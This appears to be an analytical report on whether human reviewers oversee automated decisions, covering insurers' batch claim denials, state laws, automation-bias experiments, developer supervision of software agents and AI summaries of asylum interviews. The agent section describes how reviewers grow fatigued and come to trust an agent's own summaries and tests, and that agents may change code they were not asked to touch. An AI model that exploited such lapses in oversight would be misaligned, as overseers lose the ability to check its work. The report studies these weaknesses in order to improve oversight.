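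One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed that the patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* accepts that insurers deny claims they should pay but considers this case a poor example.

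### Cigna's reply

Cigna calls the reporting inaccurate. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna adds that the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that it pays 94 per cent of these claims automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. The review happens after treatment, so it does not prevent anyone from receiving care. A doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it.

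These points suggest the harm is limited, especially compared with refusing treatment in advance, but they are little evidence of how claims are reviewed. The software pays the 94 per cent without a medical director, and the dispute concerns the rest. Cigna says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, which contradicts Muney and the former doctors.

Cigna also says that PxDx is sorting technology that involves no algorithm or artificial intelligence. That distinction could determine whether a law on AI applies to PxDx. But a doctor with 50 denials on the screen is in the same position whether a trained model or a lookup table produced them.

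### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argue that Cigna let software decide their claims when their plans promised that a medical director would. Cigna answered that doctors did decide, since they used the system to deny the claims.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's defence, a reading of the plan that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Judge Dale Drozd held that this reading conflicts with the plan's plain language, even under the standard of review most favourable to Cigna. He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

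At this stage a court assumes that the complaint is true and asks whether it describes a breach of the law. The judge therefore interpreted the plan's wording but did not decide what Cigna's doctors did. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an algorithm and denies the allegation about 1.2 seconds.

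The court looked at evidence on one question, and ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx because they offered nothing to contradict a declaration by a Cigna medical officer. The officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had no such letter. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

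By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

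### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns how software may influence a coverage decision before a person signs it. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans. The nH Predict tool uses data on similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors to cut off coverage.

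The news outlet STAT reported similar accusations from staff that month. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarises STAT's finding that the company pressed medical staff to end payments in step with the algorithm. According to STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the overall target was to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and employees who departed from the predictions risked dismissal. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is about five hours. A short stay can offset a long one under an overall target, but the target still discourages employees from granting long stays.

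UnitedHealth told STAT that the tool was only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes its procedure in more detail. About 2,000 care coordinators, who seem from the memorandum's examples to be mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These doctors have 8 to 12 weeks of training in the job and decide from the patient's clinical information, without relying on nH Predict.

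On paper this is much better than PxDx, because the person who can deny coverage has to read the file. But the memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's coverage. By influencing when a review happens, the tool can influence the decision without appearing in the doctor's reasons. If coordinators were also under pressure to match the prediction, they might refer patients they would otherwise have approved. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores when it considered what lay behind a bank's final decision.

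In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the contract claims, which concern whether UnitedHealth honoured its statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions. The court has not decided those claims, and its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly leaves open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

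That order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents that could settle the matter. They cover how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code. The court allowed requests reaching back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using the tool. It cited a 2024 Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled following the change. The increase suggests that the tool led to more denials, but naviHealth took over the whole review process at the same time, so the tool may not have been the cause.

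The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) also argues that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised human review. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence to this theory, and the plaintiffs objected that the request came too late. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

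### Laws that reserve denials to doctors

When Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request as medically unnecessary. Cigna's defence was that its medical directors were licensed physicians.

Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, makes that defence harder. An AI system, algorithm or other software tool may not deny, delay or modify care for reasons of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history, where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law covers "other software tools", so the fact that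 PxDx isn't AI would not help Cigna.

A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds has not considered 50 patients' circumstances, so SB 1120 would forbid the conduct ProPublica described. Cigna might reply that a patient's history is not "applicable" when coverage depends only on a diagnosis code, but it would still have to consider individual circumstances. The larger gap is that the law does not cover many patients. Many employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer to handle the claims, and federal benefits law generally shields those plans from state insurance rules. SB 1120 also would not have applied to the alleged use of nH Predict in Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law governs.

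Other states have chosen different wording, and the differences matter for a reviewer with a batch on the screen:

| State law | What it requires | Would it stop batch signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | A medical director individually reviews each medical-necessity denial, uses independent judgement and does not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Yes, if the regulator can find out how doctors review |
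| Texas, Senate Bill 815 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" | Probably, since the software selects the claims for denial |
| Nebraska, Legislative Bill 77 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | Doubtful: an insurer could point to the doctor's signature, or deny that it uses AI |

All three laws were in force by December 2026. Arizona's describes the reviewer's work, while Nebraska's mainly limits the machine's role, so a company can more easily satisfy Nebraska's by adding a person who does very little.

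Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In guidance from February 2024, the federal Medicare agency said an algorithm may assist with these decisions, but an insurer cannot end coverage based on a predicted length of stay alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

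If UnitedHealth describes its procedure correctly, it already did what the rule requires, but if the staff's account is correct, it breached the rule whenever it ended coverage because the predicted day had come. The rule regulates the basis for each decision and does not directly forbid a target that rewards staff for matching predictions. A doctor can therefore still write an individual justification for a denial that a coordinator referred under pressure. The named plaintiffs' denials date from 2022 to March 2024, and most of that period preceded the new rules.

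### California's and Colorado's wider rules

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement for deployers in general. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The rules do not apply to a tool if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

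Cigna's medical directors, as ProPublica describes them, would probably pass two of these tests, because they knew what a mismatch meant and had formal authority to pay the claim. They would fail the analysis test because they opened no files. The definition sets no minimum review time and no standard for how thoroughly a reviewer must search for other relevant information.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Californian regulations do not prohibit decisions that do not meet the definition. A business must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. For example, it need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties. The regulations will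 probably do little for patients like van Terheyden, because the underlying privacy statute exempts most medical information that health privacy laws already cover.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further, requiring deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the systems' impact and offer people an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. It did not require a human to review every decision beforehand. The legislature postponed the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026. It apparently replaced the act during the 2026 session with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 and keeps a form of human review after an adverse decision. If so, neither version imposes an oversight duty on Colorado deployers in December 2026.

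Cigna expected 5 per cent of people to appeal PxDx denials. If denials are reviewed only on appeal, at that rate 95 of every 100 stand without anyone having looked at them.

### What time per case can prove

If the average of 1.2 seconds is accurate, it is strong evidence that most claims got no individual review, however much the time varied between doctors. If reading a file takes at least 30 seconds, doctors read at most 1.2 ÷ 30, or 4 per cent, of the files, and at least 288,000 of the 300,000 denials went out unread. Even with a minimum of 10 seconds, barely enough to open a record, they read at most 12 per cent.

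Doctors could have read some files and still averaged 1.2 seconds per claim. A doctor who clicked through 99 claims at 0.2 seconds each and spent 100 seconds on one more would have about that average, and may have properly reviewed that last claim. To defend individual decisions, an insurer would need records of how long the doctor spent on each claim and which files the doctor opened.

Cigna could argue more persuasively that the medical judgement took place earlier. If doctors had carefully decided which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test, applying their list to a claim would be clerical work, and seeing that two codes don't match doesn't take 10 minutes. This is a reasonable way to run a payment system, but it isn't what the plans promised, on the court's reading, and it fails patients whose circumstances the list doesn't anticipate.

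A short average review time is much better evidence of inadequate review than a long one is of adequate review. A file can stay open while the reviewer is away, and a reviewer can read every page looking only for reasons to agree with the software. The doctor who handled Van Terheyden's first appeal cited his records but still upheld the denial, saying he had no documented deficiency before the test, even though the test was what revealed the deficiency. A legal minimum time per case would have stopped the batch denials but not that decision.

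Review times also don't show how many denials were wrong. A blind comparison like the one suggested for loan officers could, by having doctors review the full files without seeing the software's result. If they denied 98 per cent of the same claims, the fast signatures cost few patients money they were owed, although the doctors who signed still hadn't made the decisions. If they denied only 70 per cent, Cigna should have paid about 90,000 of the 300,000 claims.

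## Experiments on whether overseers catch errors

Cigna's doctors might have missed mistakes even if they had opened every file. Oversight laws assume that a competent person with enough time and authority will notice when a system is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on recruiters, lenders and doctors, and have asked software developers how they supervise AI in practice.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), an influential critique by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identifies two flaws in them. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because a promise of human review makes a bad system easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for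 the harm it does.

The charge that review requirements legitimise bad systems depends on the claim that people are poor at catching errors. If reviewers caught most errors, a review requirement would be a good reason to trust a system. Green wants governments to change oversight rather than simply abandon it. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its reviewers can do their job, before the public decides whether to allow it. A city, for example, would have to test its caseworkers on a benefits tool before adopting it.

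Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, as quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Experiments often leave out this pressure, which may make reviewers perform better than they would at work. But participants also have little at stake and often face an unfamiliar task, which may make them perform worse.

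### Recruiters and lenders with fair and discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to.

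The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 tokens, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

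In the summer of 2023, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI (460 people), a fair AI (474) or a generic one (477). The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic it treated as relevant. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

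Even when the AI most strongly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the strongest recommendations changed roughly one choice in 20. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

This small influence still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women, and with the fair AI this preference disappeared. The generic AI shifted choices towards men, though the size of the shift is less clear. The conference paper reports discrimination against women, while the detailed analysis in the full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes less discrimination against men overall and a bias against women among male professionals. The generic AI also made the professionals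 less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. Bankers with the generic AI earned 109.8 points on average and would have earned 119.8 by always following it. For recruiters the figures were 59.9 and 64.8. Without AI, both groups did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random. The Commission's announcement of the study said overseers were "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of AI (EU Policy Lab, 2025), which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that they obeyed the machine.

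The professionals often overrode the AI, but they rejected fair advice as readily as discriminatory advice. An auditor who saw only their override rate might have taken it as a sign of good independent judgment.

The experiment can't separate people who failed to notice the discrimination from people who noticed and accepted it, because the generic AI's advice was worth more money than the fair AI's. Anyone who refused to discriminate could expect to earn less. Real companies face the same conflict, but the design was artificial in other respects. Participants knew six facts about each stranger, got no feedback on their choices and had no training in overseeing the system. The AI's advantage may also be overstated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on.

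Interviews with 13 of the participants support the explanation that some people knowingly accepted the discrimination. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul and colleagues quote one finance worker as saying, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Interviewees believed they were better than the AI at judging individual circumstances and qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are. But if a recruiter believes her company wants the applicants the ranking favours, teaching her how the ranking works is unlikely to make her resist it.

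Gaudeul and colleagues argue that the overseer's role "must extend beyond simply approving or rejecting AI recommendations". They want systems to let people add relevant information and report mistakes. Their proposal is a sensible response to the interviews, but the experiment did not test it, because every participant could only choose between two applicants.

### Clinicians reading knee scans

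The professionals in the Commission's study relied too little on advice that would have earned them more, but doctors who read knee scans with AI sometimes relied on it too much. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Each clinician read the same 200 scans with and without AI, two weeks apart, and was randomly assigned to start with one or the other.

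With AI, clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings, compared with about 1,020 without it. Automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 errors (45.5 per cent). In these cases, a clinician who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The AI also led clinicians to correct 833 of their own errors.

| Clinicians | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
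| 9 sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| 15 other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| All 40 | 87.2% | 96.4% |

The cases that matter most for human oversight are those where the AI was wrong, about 9 per cent of readings. When the AI was wrong and a clinician had been right without it, the clinician followed the AI's mistake about 24 per cent of the time (132 of roughly 556 readings, a rough calculation from the study's figures). Clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of all readings where the AI was wrong.

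The AI alone would have been right about 91 per cent of the time. Oversight by clinicians raised that to 96.4 per cent, which cut errors by about 60 per cent. Even the least specialised doctors, who when working alone were less accurate than the AI, were more accurate than the AI when they worked with it.

Some of the 132 errors may also have been unrelated to automation bias. In about 64 readings, clinicians corrected a wrong answer even though the AI was wrong, so their answers on difficult scans evidently vary from one reading to the next.

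The conditions were good for oversight. The clinicians had the scan and the patient's history in front of them, and each case posed a single question. By contrast, a caseworker reviewing a ten-page assessment has dozens of statements to check and may have to look for the evidence in several other documents. The clinicians took about nine seconds per reading with AI and 14 without it, so a fast review is not always careless. The study was also a laboratory exercise in which no patient could be harmed.

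The researchers had warned the clinicians before the test not to rely completely on the AI. They also showed them examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and displayed the AI's confidence next to each result. The clinicians were therefore aware of automation bias in much the way that Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act envisages, but wrong diagnoses still misled them. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says the provision failed in a way it "anticipates and cannot prevent". That is a fair reading of what awareness achieved, but it leaves out the AI errors that the clinicians corrected.

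A deployer can't ask its staff whether they are biased and rely on the answer. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all denied that the AI had misled them. In the Commission's experiment, too, how much people said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

### What reduces reliance on wrong advice

One remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, clinicians did worse with AI than without it when the AI's output fell in an intermediate range, indicating uncertainty. The researchers estimated that withholding the riskiest diagnoses would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent. They calculated this by substituting each clinician's unaided answer for those scans, so no clinician used the modified system. They also used the same readings to choose which diagnoses to withhold and to estimate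 the benefit, which tends to inflate the estimate.

In a more recent simulation, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied selectively withholding AI predictions in healthcare, which they report in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*. They found that withholding helped when the human was the better judge, but that showing every prediction was preferable when the AI was better. A deployer considering this approach therefore has to know how well its own staff perform without the system. The professionals in the Commission's experiment chose no better than chance on their own, so hiding the AI's advice from them would not have helped.

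Research on human-AI combinations in general shows a similar pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and others of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when the humans were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better, so the knee study is something of an exception. The review also found losses in decision tasks but gains in tasks that create something, such as a text. This is encouraging for people who edit AI drafts, but a better draft can still contain a false statement, which is why researchers testing AI-written patient messages count the errors that doctors leave in.

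Explanations have a disappointing record of helping overseers catch AI errors. In a study published in JAMA in December 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Half saw the AI's decision with an explanation and half saw only the decision, according to OR Manager's *Study* (2023). A sound model improved their accuracy, and explanations improved it further. A systematically biased model made them less accurate, and explanations did not significantly help, Healthcare Dive reports. These image-based explanations were about the model's reasoning, whereas a caseworker who is shown the passage in the interview notes that supports a statement can check the passage herself.

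Reviewers can also judge the case before they see the AI's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this as a "pre-commitment mechanism", because it prevents reviewers from anchoring on the AI's answer and records their independent judgment. Measures that make people think before accepting an answer are called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in a 2021 experiment that these can reduce overreliance, although people may dislike systems that use them.

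Judging a case before seeing the system's output works better when that output is a score or a recommendation than when it is a long text. The caseworker can decide from the file whether an applicant qualifies for benefits and then compare her conclusion with the system's, which would protect her against a wrong recommendation. But she can't form an opinion in advance on each of the 60 statements in a long text, so she could reach the right decision and still overlook the false warning on page seven.

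Training seems to help only if it changes what people check. Clinicians in the knee study still followed wrong diagnoses despite the warnings, but the study had no unwarned group, so the warnings may have prevented some errors. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based hiring, found that how intensively people verify the system's output affects the quality of their decisions. It concludes that both the organisation's rules and the software's design matter.

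Regulators already recommend planting errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. It suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Both methods involve monitoring staff, and an employer could misuse the data to rate their performance. Staff may also learn to score well without checking more carefully.

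Organisations that adopt these remedies should test them on their own staff. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that the reviews generally recommended remedies without assessing how well they work. Individual experiments, such as the one on cognitive forcing, have tested remedies, but their results may not carry over from a short laboratory task to a caseworker's thirtieth file of the day.

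### Developers who supervise software agents

A software agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, such as adding a feature to a program. Developers who use one must oversee what it does as well as what it produces. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The study describes how skilled and well-resourced people work but does not measure how many errors they miss.

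The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, drafted a plan with it and divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test. After it finished, they compared the new code with the old and ran tests. They rarely watched the agent at work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. How closely they checked the code depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

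The developers had four ways of saving time on the final review:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers. Such agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct if both agents rely on the same underlying model, since they may make the same mistake.

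Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some are much safer than others. Software tests can check thousands of lines of code automatically, though the developers knew that the value of this check depended on the quality of the tests. A caseworker has no such tests for a ten-page assessment. If she reads only the summary at the top, she is relying on the system's own description of its work.

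Developers in the interviews also said that when they asked an agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. An approve-or-reject control creates the same problem if rejecting a draft produces a new one. A caseworker who rejects a ten-page assessment because of one false sentence gets ten new pages, and the nine she had already checked may have changed.

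Agents often ask for permission before they act, which could in principle keep the user involved. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), users who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper takes this claim from earlier work and adds no measurements, and the interviews with developers did not measure attention either. It is therefore unclear how many requests people can handle before their attention drops, or how much a rest restores it.

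The paper proposes asking for approval less often. An organisation could specify in advance what an agent may do without approval, let software check whatever needs no human judgement, and present related actions together after the agent finishes a unit of work. Grouping helps a reviewer see how the changes fit together. But Cigna's doctors also reviewed in batches, so grouping is useful only if the reviewer examines the individual items and can easily change one of them.

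The paper mainly argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let a system do the work get less practice at it, so they become worse at forming an independent view and more inclined to accept its output. Developers may then train the next version of the system on their approvals. If tired reviewers approve confident text that is easy to skim, the next version could produce more of it, which would make its errors harder to notice.

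The evidence for this is uneven. Some of it comes from studies of other activities, such as one that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, and the paper presents the training loop as a potential danger. It considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This reply is convincing for agents that act quickly, but less so for written drafts, which a caseworker can read at whatever pace her employer allows. Her skills may still decline if she never writes an assessment herself. The city could have her write some without AI, though this would take up part of the time it hoped to save.

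### Whether the law can require awareness, and whether oversight is futile

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act's clause on automation bias can work. The clause requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but awareness is hard to enforce and may not prevent errors. The duty falls on the provider, although the deployer's working conditions are among the causes of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The draft European standard on human oversight partly does this by including a clause on testing for automation bias.

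The knee study supports their doubts about awareness. *Beyond Automation*, an October 2026 article on medical responsibility, warns that automation bias can turn a clinician into a "procedural confirmer of machine output". Several of its conditions for real oversight, such as time and authority, depend on the deployer, so Article 26 may reduce automation bias more than the clause that explicitly mentions it.

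Wilson and colleagues criticise organisations for "humanwashing", which they compare to greenwashing. An organisation humanwashes when it uses a phrase such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The phrase suits a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back to its motors. A system that decides on loans has no such loop, so an applicant cannot tell from the phrase who looked at the application, when, or with what power to change the result. Wilson and colleagues also see a legal incentive to use the phrase, because the GDPR's protections for solely automated decisions no longer apply once a human takes part.

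They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. If the human has no evident effect on decisions, they think the organisation is probably humanwashing. This is a good test for a sales brochure, but it could be unfair to a deployer whose reviewers catch errors but who has never measured this.

These findings do not show that oversight is futile. Wilson and colleagues themselves think people and machines can complement each other if designers attend to how they work together, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* attributes most failures to poor design. The knee study shows that reviewers can remove many of a system's errors when they can see the evidence. The behaviour of the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides is weak evidence of what well-supported advisers could have done.

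If supporters of this defence blame every failure on poor implementation, no result could count against oversight. A deployer can avoid this problem by deciding before a test what share of planted errors its reviewers must catch, and by withdrawing the system if they fall short after reasonable improvements.

Oversight also has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects it with accountability, empathy and the prevention of discrimination. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their case and answer for the decision, even if that person is no better than the system at finding mistakes. But the caseworker's empathy does not remove a false warning from the file, and an organisation that promises to catch such errors needs evidence that its reviewers can find them. Green would require the organisation to produce that evidence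 before it adopts the system, whereas Article 26 does not expressly require such evidence at any stage.

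## AI summaries of asylum interviews

Before the UK Home Office gave its asylum caseworkers an AI tool that summarises interviews, it tested the tool on real cases and published the results. The trial gives a usable estimate of the time the tool saves, but much weaker evidence on whether caseworkers notice the tool's mistakes.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Unlike the system in the benefits office, it does not recommend a decision. But each summary contains many claims about what happened to a person, and one false claim could contribute to sending that person back to a country where they face torture.

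### What the caseworker has to decide

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, explains the two stages of an asylum decision under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022. The caseworker first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would face persecution on return, without protection.

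The Immigration Rules require the decision-maker to consider all material facts. A judgment quoted in the opinion holds that she must give "everything capable of having a bearing" the weight it deserves, however small. An applicant's passing remark may therefore matter as much as the main story.

The caseworker uses the summary after the interview, when she returns to the case to decide it. She can compare it with her memory if she conducted the interview, but not if she inherited the case. Staff turnover is high. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, his report as Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42.2 per cent a year, typically after about 11 months in the job.

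### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Caseworkers with the tool spent on average 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of 32 per cent. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it, although the caseworkers reported the times themselves.

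Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed from the pilot the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool combined with a full expert check. Because caseworkers never saw the errors the specialists had found, the pilot could not produce an error detection rate of the kind the EDPS recommends.

Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase. Of these, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It doesn't state how many people that was, but 6 of the 26 would be 23 per cent. The second survey received just six replies, which the department left out of its analysis.

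None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because the clinicians in the knee study also denied that AI had misled them. The department also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its standards in both groups. However, it does not give the sample size, and its quality checks were unreliable. In the year to October 2025, senior caseworkers rechecked specialists' assessments of decisions and found only 38 per cent satisfactory. Tuckett notes that this was an improvement on the previous 12 months, which include the pilot.

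### From pilot to everyday use

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. Specialists now check only a sample of summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that they have checked 203 since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 of those failed again.

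Those 30 are about 15 per cent of the full sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' view that both 22 and 15 per cent are significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the specialists may have used different criteria in the pilot. But the later figures don't suggest that the tool has improved enough to make the full check unnecessary.

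Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, estimates that 0.3 per cent of summaries were checked between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases. Even if there were only 10,000, a 15 per cent failure rate would mean 1,500 bad summaries. Caseworkers can report problems to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Many people who notice an error won't report it, so the inbox can't measure how many errors caseworkers catch, and the Home Office can hardly rely on it to find the rest.

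It is also unclear whether the tool has sped up decisions. The campaigners calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent, Electronic Immigration Network reports. Many other things affect these figures, including the number of people waiting for a decision, so they do not show that the tool slowed decisions.

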